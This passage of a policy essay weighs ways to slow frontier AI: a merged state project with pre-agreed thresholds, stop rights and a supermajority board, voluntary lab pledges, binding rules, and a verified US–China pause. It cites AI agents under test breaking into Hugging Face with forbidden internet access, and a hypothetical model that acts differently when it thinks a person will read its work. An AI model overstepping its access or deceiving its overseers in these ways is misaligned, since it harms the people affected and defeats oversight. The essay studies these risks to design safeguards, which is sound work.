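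The outside investigation would probably have taken much longer. OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues each published a report about five weeks after the admission. Security officials told Harris and Harris that the ordinary Top Secret clearance process is too slow, so three researchers without clearances could hardly have arrived within weeks. If they had got in, the government would have decided what they could publish. One of them also wrote a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. On a classified project, she would probably have needed permission to publish it.

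Congress would have had a harder time too. Some members could have asked questions in private, but only if they knew the project had run the test. Hawley started his inquiry because he could read OpenAI's report and see the gaps in it.

### Letting some people look

The government could clear a group of outside reviewers in advance, so that they could start work on the day of an incident. Harris and Harris want a faster and better clearance process for the project's staff, and they would expand a programme that already helps the national laboratories employ foreigners. Reviewers could use the same routes. But they would depend on the government for their access, and it can revoke the clearance of someone whose advice it dislikes, as it did with Oppenheimer.

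METR wants independent investigators to look into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so a narrower one could first give the public the basic facts, including which models took part, what safeguards were active and whether the agents deceived anyone. A state project could publish most of that without helping a rival build anything. It would have more reason to keep the causes secret, because explaining them might reveal how it trains its models, but it could let the cleared reviewers examine them. The project could also do what Wijk and colleagues did in the July investigation. They opened their report by stating whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions, so readers knew how far to trust the rest.

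Kokotajlo would go much further, telling the public what the newest systems can do and letting scientists study them and criticise the safety case (the written argument that a system is safe). The weights would stay secure. Once a system passed certain tests, the developer would publish its best internal scores and give at least 10,000 outside researchers heavily monitored access to every model it still used internally. He thinks this would bring between ten and a thousand times as much brainpower to the problem.

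Access for researchers is the riskiest part. A rival can learn from a model's answers without its weights. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* notes claims that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model partly on ChatGPT's outputs. With 10,000 users, some would probably work for Beijing, and monitoring might not catch them all. Publishing the safety case is much less risky. Kokotajlo thinks China would learn little from the safety case that it couldn't get by spying, and a Chinese lab that had stolen the model might even read the warnings and slow down.

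### Fewer people to object

Forethought guesses that, overall, centralising would probably do more harm than good because it concentrates power. A single project would have no American competitor with the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. Its leaders could more easily give the AI secret loyalties to one person or group, which would make a seizure of power easier.

People outside the project would also have less access to advanced AI, because the project wouldn't need to sell its best models to keep up with competitors. Hugging Face's experience suggests this could hurt defenders. The commercial models it first tried refused to analyse the attack because their safety filters couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

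Congress could limit the project's powers and require it to let many companies adapt and sell its models. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, because a project with enough power could ignore them, whereas separate companies have to compete to survive.

The authors say it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, and think nobody should be very confident that it would be good. Their guess depends partly on the view that regulation could curb the worst of the racing between separate American labs. If it can't, a merger looks better than they suggest.

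## What rules would let a state project stop itself?

Forethought doubts that a powerful project would keep to its rules, but Congress would still need good ones when it created the project, since a director with orders to hurry is unlikely to ask for them later. The fullest set is in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed specialists in AI safety and governance. She assumes that a single project under direct state control exists and asks how to make it less dangerous. She takes no position on whether the government should merge the labs, or on how likely it is to try.

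Her project would probably begin as a race. She wants the United States to stop autocratic states from using AI to dominate the world, but she also wants the project's leaders to be free to stop racing to build AGI if the evidence suggests they can't do it safely.

### Alarms agreed in advance

Before training a model, the project would write down which abilities would force it to stop, such as being able to guide an amateur through making and releasing a biological weapon. It would do this first because people who have spent a year on a model will find reasons to dismiss a test result showing that it is dangerous. The labs' own safety policies contain similar thresholds, but Hastings-Woodhouse finds many of them vague and thinks competition undermines them anyway. Competition would matter less to a project with no American rival.

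The project would also set lower thresholds, at which staff have to report an ability but don't yet have to stop. Technical teams would report regularly, perhaps every quarter, and whenever a model showed an ability on the list. They would also report each time "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grew by a set factor. When she wrote, OpenAI's policy called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A project whose effective compute grew tenfold in a year would report about three times under OpenAI's rule and once under Google DeepMind's.

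Many of the tests don't exist yet. The tests labs use now mostly measure abilities well below the catastrophic level, and tests of the worst abilities would be expensive to run. Hastings-Woodhouse says clear evidence that researchers can't develop good tests in time should itself trigger a pause. This rule is strict because it treats missing evidence as a reason to stop.

### Who may stop a run

Any technical worker, however junior, could halt a training run at once by calling a senior colleague on a rota, who would carry out the instruction. The colleague would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Toyota gives its assembly-line workers a similar right to stop production, and after several fatal accidents in the 1970s, airlines began training junior crew to speak up.

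The President could order a halt too. The data centres would have no outside connection, so he couldn't use a remote switch and would have to go through the point of contact. This would be most useful when the danger came from outside the project, for example if China threatened to attack. If a worker stopped a run, a board, not the President, would have the final say on restarting it.

Such a broad right to stop runs would lead to false alarms. Suppose the project has 1,000 technical staff, and each of them stops a run by mistake once every five years. That makes 200 halts a year. If each lasts three hours, the project loses 25 days, or about 7 per cent of the year. Someone who wants a slowdown would gladly accept that delay, but a director under pressure might make life unpleasant for people who stop runs, and staff would then stop using the right.

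A spy posing as a worried engineer could also abuse the power to pause a run. Hastings-Woodhouse considers having staff request a pause instead, with the safety teams reviewing each request quickly. She thinks it is more cautious to let staff stop the run before the review, because nobody can rule out an AI improving itself dangerously within hours. Any pause longer than an hour would need senior approval, which limits the damage a saboteur could do.

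### Four checkpoints and a board

Except in emergencies, each model would have to pass four checkpoints: before pretraining, after it, before staff use the model inside the project, and before the model gets access to more systems, data or compute. At each one, the technical team would have to present the board with a safety case showing that the risk was acceptably low. If it couldn't, the project wouldn't proceed. American nuclear regulators similarly require reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown is likely to happen less than once in 10,000 years.

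The checkpoint before internal use is the one that would help lab A, which was worried about what its newest model might do inside the lab. The board could, for example, approve safety experiments but refuse research aimed at building better models. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a hard limit on how much the project's AI systems may speed up its research. If the systems made research 30 times faster, people might need to do 30 times as much reviewing, and a project with 100 reviewers is unlikely to find another 2,900.

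The board would consist of civilians with technical expertise, and Congress would give it legal power to forbid a training run. Its membership could follow that of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. The President nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The nuclear board, however, can only make recommendations to the Department of Energy. Finding members may be hard, because most of the 111 AI experts in a survey cited by Hastings-Woodhouse hadn't heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

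The project would need a supermajority vote of its board to pass a checkpoint or to restart after a pause. If that means two-thirds, a five-member board needs four votes to continue, so two members can stop the project or keep it stopped. If each member independently votes to stop with probability 0.3, the board would stop the project with probability 0.16 under simple majority rule and 0.47 under the two-thirds rule. In the racing ending of *AI 2027*, the joint committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which would not have been enough under a two-thirds rule.

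### One warning, from the engineer to the board

Suppose the project's next model has passed the checkpoint after pretraining and is still in training. At two in the morning, an engineer notices that the model solves problems differently when its instructions suggest that a person will read its work. No listed threshold covers this, but she suspects the model is hiding something. She phones the point of contact, who stops the run.

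Within the hour she sends a short report to two teams. The audit team checks whether the project is following its own rules and whether its safety methods work. The risk monitors only estimate how likely a catastrophe is and have no say in what to do about it. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended that agencies distinguish between estimating a risk and managing it, but it did not recommend giving the two jobs to separate staff. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the staff too, because people who want to beat China may talk themselves into a low estimate.

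Both teams find the engineer's worry credible, so within several more hours the board and a senior official in the executive branch know about it. Washington has delivered urgent messages this quickly before. In 1959 it set up a system for urgent intelligence messages, and in the system's first year the time they took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one.

If the teams had dismissed her worry, she could have filed a formal dissent. The process would follow the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a panel of three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the disagreement. The panel would have to try to resolve the disagreement as well as record it, and she could appeal. Someone else could present her case to keep her anonymous, though her colleagues might still identify her because they would know who had been on shift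 at two in the morning. Current law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but that is hard to prove about a model that might be hiding something. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

The team that wants to restart its run now writes a safety case, which attributes the odd behaviour to the wording of the instructions and includes good scores on honesty tests. The risk monitors estimate a 1 in 50 chance that the model is deliberately deceiving people, and the board's limit for this kind of risk is 1 in 1,000. Three board members still find the safety case convincing and vote to restart, but two vote against, so the run stays stopped.

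If the pause looks likely to last, a division that tracks China's progress and plans for crises would take over the problem. It would be separate from the teams building the models, so that nobody could exaggerate Chinese progress to justify hurrying. Its plan would be to tell China that the United States had paused, show it evidence of the danger if possible, and start talks on a treaty.

A treaty would need a way to check that both sides were complying, so Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a verification team at one of the Department of Energy's laboratories work on inspections, remote sensing and chips that block forbidden computations. She cites one estimate that a prototype of the chip mechanism would take about 18 months, and another that such controls might take several years to develop and deploy. The American lead is perhaps seven months, so the team would have to start long before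 a treaty was needed. It could start early because it doesn't need the project's secrets. Its staff could have lighter clearances and work with foreign colleagues, as American and Soviet scientists did in 1988 when they tested ways of monitoring each other's nuclear explosions.

These rules might have helped OpenAI last summer. If forbidden internet access had been on the list, the team that saw it in late May would have had to tell the company's leaders, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But the right to stop a run mainly covers training, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested. A project that adopted the design should extend that right to tests.

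### A safety case nobody can write yet

Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that researchers can't yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, and may still be unable to when the project is ready to train one. But she insists that the project should never go ahead without a full safety case. She concludes that "pauses are likely to be necessary", and that following her rules would delay AGI until there are scientific breakthroughs.

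This makes the design more useful for a slowdown than its title suggests. Under most plans, someone in Washington has to choose to pause while China is catching up. Under this one, the project would stop by default at the first checkpoint for which nobody could write a good enough safety case, and it would continue only if four of the five board members agreed.

But a government that created the project to race would probably notice this and weaken the rules before signing them. It could also leave the rules intact and appoint a board that accepts more risk. The board sets the risk limit, so if it raised the limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, the engineer's run could restart without anyone breaking a rule.

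A strict standard would also give staff a strong incentive to make safety cases convincing, whether or not they were true, because the use of billions of dollars' worth of chips would depend on the board's decision. This could lead to the persuasive but wrong estimates that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. The risk monitors and auditors are meant to resist this pressure, but they would rely on the same immature tests.

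Anthropic's old promise to pause was a similar rule, and the company dropped it. A law would be harder to drop, since Congress would have to vote to change it.

### Could the board bind a President?

The board matters most when the President wants to continue, because he wouldn't need its permission to pause. Nine months after Hastings-Woodhouse published her design, the Supreme Court made it much easier for him to continue over the board's objection.

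In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, because her service didn't fit his administration's priorities. By law, he could remove her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct in office. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that this limit was unconstitutional, and overruled a 1935 decision that had protected such officials. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that people who use the President's power must answer to him, so that he can answer to the voters, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the decision "grievously wrong".

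The ruling concerned only the FTC, but the President can probably now remove members of dozens of similar bodies at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The same would probably be true of the AI board, because its power to forbid training runs in a government project is hard to classify as anything but executive.

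The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates. On the same day, it let Lisa Cook, one of the Reserve's governors, keep her job for now because the administration hadn't given her a chance to argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). It also upheld the governors' legal protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI board would not have.

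The 1935 decision still applies only to a body that "exercises no part of the executive power", according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026). Congress could therefore probably protect a board's members from being fired by the President or give the board power to stop the project, but not both. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work, according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. A protected board of this kind could still read the safety cases and warn Congress when the project had ignored a bad one, which would matter if the project kept most of its work secret.

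A board with binding power could still help. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still set rules for how a board votes, such as a supermajority requirement or a quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present. Suppose that after the 3–2 vote to restart the engineer's run, the President fires the two members who voted against it. If the law requires two-thirds of those voting, the remaining three can restart the run that afternoon. If it requires four votes, the President has to get a new member through a Senate that might refuse. Congress would also have to stop him from filling the seat with an acting member. Trump did something similar at the FTC, where he fired both Democrats and left two commissioners, both Republicans.

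What happens when the board can't act matters just as much. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules the project needs approval to continue, so it stays stopped if the board is empty. If the law instead let the project continue until the board voted to halt it, the President could prevent that vote by firing board members. The Congressional Research Service warns that voting rules like Hastings-Woodhouse's may leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all. That is a serious drawback for most agencies, but it is what supporters of a slowdown want here.

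Nobody knows whether the Supreme Court would accept a rule that lets two people freeze a national security project. The Court has never questioned general rules about how agencies carry out their work, but this rule is much more targeted, and a President might argue that it interferes with his command of the armed forces. Truman's defeat over the steel mills suggests that his argument would be weaker if Congress had passed a clear law. But he could also order the staff to restart the run, and in a secret project it might be months before anyone outside found out.

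Staff who refused might not be well protected. The Court left open whether the President can directly remove officials whom agency heads appoint, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the Court's reasoning may also affect job protections for ordinary civil servants. The point of contact may therefore be as easy to replace as the board.

Some people might want a stop that no American President could cancel. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a project with data centres in several member countries, half of them in the United States, and kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could use. A President could fire the members of an American board, but not the leaders of other countries. The United States would have to let those leaders switch off American data centres, which a government worried about falling behind China would find very hard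 to accept.

### A project that only pretrains

Forethought suggests another approach, in which a central project might only pretrain models and test their safety. A comment under Forethought's note describes a "Pre-Training Project" that would pretrain models, assess catastrophic risks and do any further training those two jobs required. More than five companies would then adapt the models, build products and sell access to them.

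The main aim is to keep the project from becoming too powerful. It couldn't charge monopoly prices or spend large profits on lobbying, because it would sell nothing to the public. Only the project could increase the compute used in pretraining, so the labs could no longer race each other at that stage. If its engineers found something alarming, the project could refuse to start the next run, and no American company could start one instead. The companies would also employ people who understood the models well enough to notice problems, a check that a fully merged project would lack.

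However, a pause would cover less, because the companies could keep using reinforcement learning to improve the last model they had received, just as Anthropic can while it delays pretraining. The project could apply two of Hastings-Woodhouse's four checkpoints by itself, the ones around pretraining. The other two, before internal use and before new permissions, would also come up at every company, so someone would have to supervise all the companies, much as a regulator would supervise separate labs. Giving more companies access would also give spies more ways to get at the models.

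The proposal also lets the project train AI agents to do AI research, since it would need them for its own work. Those agents could speed up development of the next model, so the proposal would still need something like the checkpoint before internal use and a limit on how far AI may accelerate research.

The companies would also want the next model. Their products would depend on the project's models, so during a long pause they would fall behind Chinese products and could do little about it. They would probably lobby Congress to end the pause, and their money and customers would give them more influence than the engineer who asked for it.

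## Can the labs be slowed down without merging them?

A project that only pretrains would leave the companies separate. Other proposals create no project and rely on promises between the labs, laws that bind all of them, or an agreement with China. If any of these could give lab A its six months, there would be little reason to accept the secrecy of a merged project or the power it would give one President. Each proposal depends on who decides to slow down, who checks, what happens to anyone who cheats, and whether China can use the time to catch up.

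### Promises between rivals

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. They wrote that the world lacks the tools to deliberately control the pace of the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they don't want a pause but do want the option of one.

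The letter suggests that many people in rival labs see the problem as an assurance game, in which each lab would stop if it could trust the others to stop too. It isn't much evidence about how the companies themselves see the problem.

Amodei proposed three steps in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside the labs, the labs would coordinate the pace of development, and countries would cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Those pledges don't cover the second step, which is the one lab A needs. Three days later Mark Zuckerberg, whose chief scientist had signed the July letter, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's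 *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Outsiders can't easily confirm that a lab such as Anthropic has delayed its next training run, but evaluators working inside two labs could tell each whether the other had really stopped. If one lab broke its promise to stop, though, the other could do little except start training again.

Coordinating the pace might also be illegal. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, and a good motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The labs could argue that their case is different, but a court might not agree.

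The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants Congress and the antitrust agencies to protect labs that share information about threats. It says the current bill would protect a company only after a long and expensive lawsuit had begun, and it wants judges to dismiss such suits promptly. But the proposal is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from copying American models, and it wouldn't cover an agreement to delay training.

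A little-used part of the Defense Production Act might let the labs slow down together without merging. It lets the President approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives the companies a legal defence against antitrust suits. The government used it in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. The labs could use it to agree on a pause, but the administration would have to decide that a pause served national defence, which Trump seems unlikely to do.

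On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a milder measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reports, but it has no legal force. Getting Meta and xAI to sign the same document as Anthropic was an achievement, but a company could have all three safeguards in place and still start its next training run early.

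None of these promises binds a Chinese lab. If the American labs kept them, they could pause together until China caught up, just as a merged project could. In the hypothetical case, that takes nine months.

### One limit for every lab

Promises don't help against a lab that wants to race, so in his essay of 30 November Amodei asked for mandatory testing of frontier models and for powers to block them. The government showed with Fable 5 in June that it can hold back a model without a merger. Nolan reports that OpenAI also had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. But blocking releases doesn't restrict training or internal use, so it does little to slow AI development.

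IFP pays more attention to internal use. It points out that neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. It supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, which would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The reporting rule would have helped in late May only if the forbidden internet access had counted as a critical incident.

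IFP also defines "pacing", which the employees' letter leaves vague. Under its proposal, the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, would consult the companies and outside experts, then decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a lab crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to customers, new applications or safety research.

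Suppose a rule requires every lab to stop when its model reaches a listed threshold. If lab A reaches one in January and lab B reaches it in March, A loses its two-month lead, but B can't overtake it, so A can study its model for as long as the threshold holds. The labs don't have to trust each other or stop on the same day. The rule fails if B can cross the threshold unnoticed, or if A's model shows warning signs that don't match any listed threshold.

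This example is stricter than what IFP recommends. IFP doesn't think automated research justifies a slowdown today, isn't asking companies to commit to a particular set of guidelines, and says a paced frontier might still move much faster than it does now.

CAISI would check on the labs by placing its own staff inside them. IFP wants it to have 184 staff and at least $84 million a year, and to subsidise compute for the labs' alignment teams. Anthropic's non-cancellable compute contracts come to about $41 billion a year, so CAISI's whole budget would pay for about 18 hours of them. IFP calls $84 million a minimum, but the government would need far more to buy alignment research on the scale that a merged project's director could order.

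A rule about how labs use their chips would cost the government much less. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, gives the example of requiring companies to use 80 per cent of their compute for customers and 20 per cent for research and development. According to IFP, leading companies now use more compute to develop new models than to serve customers. A lab that split its compute evenly between the two would have to cut its research compute by 60 per cent. If progress grows with the square root of compute, the lab would slow to about 63 per cent of its present pace. The rule would not give alignment research any more compute. If it exempted safety research, labs would be tempted to label other work as safety, much as OpenAI did with its 20 per cent pledge.

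IFP's first step for dealing with China is to lengthen the American lead. It estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China and a lead of about eight months. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the compute advantage to more than a hundredfold, which would add several months to the lead. Preventing Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models might add another seven, by an industry estimate. In the best case, the lead would exceed two years. These figures are optimistic and come from people who favour the controls, but even a third of the gain would exceed the 3.3 months that a merger added, at best, in the hypothetical race described earlier.

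Kokotajlo thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He thinks Chinese progress builds largely on American progress, so slowing the American labs would slow the Chinese ones too. If he's right, A's nine-month lead would last somewhat longer than nine months during a pause, with or without a merger.

A law also depends on the President to enforce it. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, he could probably replace the head of a licensing agency as easily as the members of a project's board. But private labs can sue, as Anthropic did, and a cautious lab can still stop on its own when the President wants everyone to hurry. The director of a government project would find both much harder.

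### A slowdown that two rivals can check

Merging or regulating the American labs can slow AI down only for as long as their lead over China allows, and Kokotajlo doesn't think that is enough time. He expects the alignment problem to take more than a year to solve, and probably more than a decade if only humans worked on it. In response, his team at the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents its plan, called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, companies are on course to build superintelligence in 2030, but a deal between the United States and China delays it until 2040.

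The deal that hardlyworking1 describes in *Executive summary* starts with every country declaring its compute and the whole world temporarily halting new training runs. Data centres can probably keep running existing models, with monitoring to show that they aren't training new ones. Training resumes under joint rules after long negotiations.

The next step is to control the chips. Astral Codex Ten explains that only a few companies design AI chips and few factories can make them, so the two governments could order these firms to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to watch. Existing chips are harder to find, but most are in enormous data centres, and sales records would help trace the rest. The AI Futures Project thinks this would account for 98.5 per cent of them. The chips would go to licensed data centres where each side could inspect the other's work. The monitoring equipment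 doesn't exist yet and would take a year or two to develop.

Data centres that train models would then publish logs of their activity, including how they built each model and tried to align it, while those that serve customers would keep conversations private. Each country would regulate its own companies, and everyone could check what the others were doing. *total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this openness the "beating heart" of the plan because it is the main way the countries would settle what the rules should be.

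Under one proposal, existing companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, would keep training models up to a shared ceiling, which the US and China would raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, everyone would stop at AIs about as good as the best human experts. Vast numbers of those AIs would then work on alignment in guarded data centres, while AIs from other companies and countries monitored them. If they hadn't solved alignment by 2040, the pause could continue.

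A country that cheated would lose its new data centres. The United States would build them in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* adds that the chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the rival country. If China caught America cheating, it could stop sending the messages or destroy the buildings without bombing American soil. The paper calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", which resembles the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

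A country could still hide some chips. If 1.5 per cent of existing chips stayed hidden while the declared stock grew a hundredfold, the hidden chips would be about 0.015 per cent of the total. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason the plan isn't meant to last a century.

### Why they don't want one project

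*AI 2040* proposes nearly the opposite of a merger, because it aims for many companies in many countries to reach roughly the same level. *AI 2027*, by the same authors, includes an ending in which Washington pools the labs' compute.

Kokotajlo's main objection is to monopoly. If AIs come to run the economy and the armed forces, whoever controls the only powerful group of AIs will control almost everything, whether that person is a chief executive or a president. He also objects to secrecy. Government audits of a secretive company would only shift the danger from the company to the government, because a president could secretly order the AIs to be loyal to him in a constitutional crisis. If the training records were public, academics, nonprofits and rival companies would look for faults in them, and regulators could read their findings.

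The deal would also spread computing power between countries. Forethought gives the project's own estimates of how the world's AI compute would be divided:

| | Before the deal | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% |
| China | 8% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 12% | 45% |

That is a lot for an American President to give up, but in return he would get a slowdown that could continue even after the US lost its lead, which no merger can achieve.

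AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* sees a kernel of truth in many rival plans, including a Manhattan project to beat China. AI Futures Project puts the chance that governments will do something like its own plan at between 5 and 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo cites a chance of about 15 per cent that the plan would end in total catastrophe even if they did so.

A reader who commented on the launch of *AI 2040* thought it had left out the most likely outcome, a government takeover of the companies. He argued that voters dislike the companies and that candidates will compete to offer the simplest answer. He also doubted that Washington could make a deal with China about superintelligence while leaving the technology in private hands. He may be right about the politics, but an emergency halt to training would give the government most of the control it could get by seizing the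 labs. A takeover might also make a deal harder to reach, because Beijing would have to trust a secret American state project instead of several companies that publish their research.

### If the deal breaks

Forethought's main criticism is that the plan would make a breakdown more dangerous. Compute would keep growing while software progress was paused, by about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and a further hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make a burst of AI self-improvement about five times as fast. A burst that took a year in 2030 would therefore take two weeks in 2033 and about a day in 2040. Companies would also have published methods that the rules forbade them to use, and anyone who cheated could start using them immediately.

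How much this matters depends on what would happen without a deal. If such a burst would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it faster would do little extra harm. If compute shortages would have prevented it and the risk of extinction was only 10 per cent, the plan could make things much worse. A merged project would have a milder version of the same problem, because any chips it added during a pause would make the race faster afterwards.

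The plan relies on the threat of destruction to prevent a breakdown, and Forethought doubts that either country would carry out the threat. Suppose China catches America cheating in 2040, when China has more than half as much compute as America. If China destroys the new American data centres, America will destroy China's, and both will be left with their stored chips. China would then have only a tenth as much compute as America, in the middle of a race. Both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, and even a few days' hesitation might be too long. Forethought is still sympathetic to the plan, but leans towards banning new chip factories and data centres and letting software improve slowly instead.

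It also warns that the plan could leave China far stronger than it is today. If the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed anything, China would enter the race with much more compute and all the published American methods.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the deal would still require each country to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring devices, the inspectors, and whoever settled disputes. He notes that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems don't exist. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan has no procedure for resolving a disagreement before one side starts destroying data centres, and asks whether the idea is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The complaint seems fair, though negotiators could add a procedure, as they have in ordinary arms treaties.

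### Where the talks stand

The AI talks between the United States and China fall far short of Plan A. After Trump met Xi in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. Trump hasn't explained the joint guardrails he announced on 20 November.

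Before the dialogue began, IFP wanted the two governments to use it to draft guidelines on automated AI research and discuss which verification tools each would accept. American and Chinese companies have both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024. But tools for checking such an agreement are a long way off. IFP says that barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification, even by some optimistic counts. It proposes that government and industry form a consortium to build small test clusters, have teams sign mock agreements about how to use them, and pay prizes to anyone who cheats without being caught or who catches a cheat. That would test some of the things that Friedman says the parties would have to take on trust.

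Kokotajlo compares the deal he wants to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) quote him saying that hundreds of officials from each country would be in constant contact, as the wartime staffs were, even though the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project. He thinks the nuclear non-proliferation treaty is a weaker comparison, because a country's own nuclear weapons are unlikely to turn on it. The present dialogue, with an emergency channel and occasional meetings, is a start, but it would need to grow a great deal before either country could verify a pause.

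### The routes and a merger compared

The entries below are rough judgements, and they assume that people carry out each plan more or less as its supporters intend.

| | Voluntary coordination | Binding rules for separate labs | Verified US–China deal | Merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of pausing | Low, because one holdout can end it | Fairly high, if the rules cover training and internal use | High once the deal works, and a pause can outlast the American lead | High if the President agrees, but only until China catches up |
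| Compute for alignment | Each lab decides | Rules can free chips, but the government may have to pay for safety work | Very large by the mid-2030s | Large and quick to move, if the director wants it |
| Secrecy | Ordinary company secrecy, with some outside evaluators | Companies keep most secrets from the public but tell the government more | Very little about training | Very high |
| Speed of setting up | Weeks for promises, longer with antitrust approval | Weeks with existing powers, probably a year or more with a new law | Several years | Months at best, and longer if owners sue |
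| Exposure to one leader's choices | Low | Moderate, since the President enforces the rules but labs can sue | Shared, though either country's leader could end the deal | Very high |
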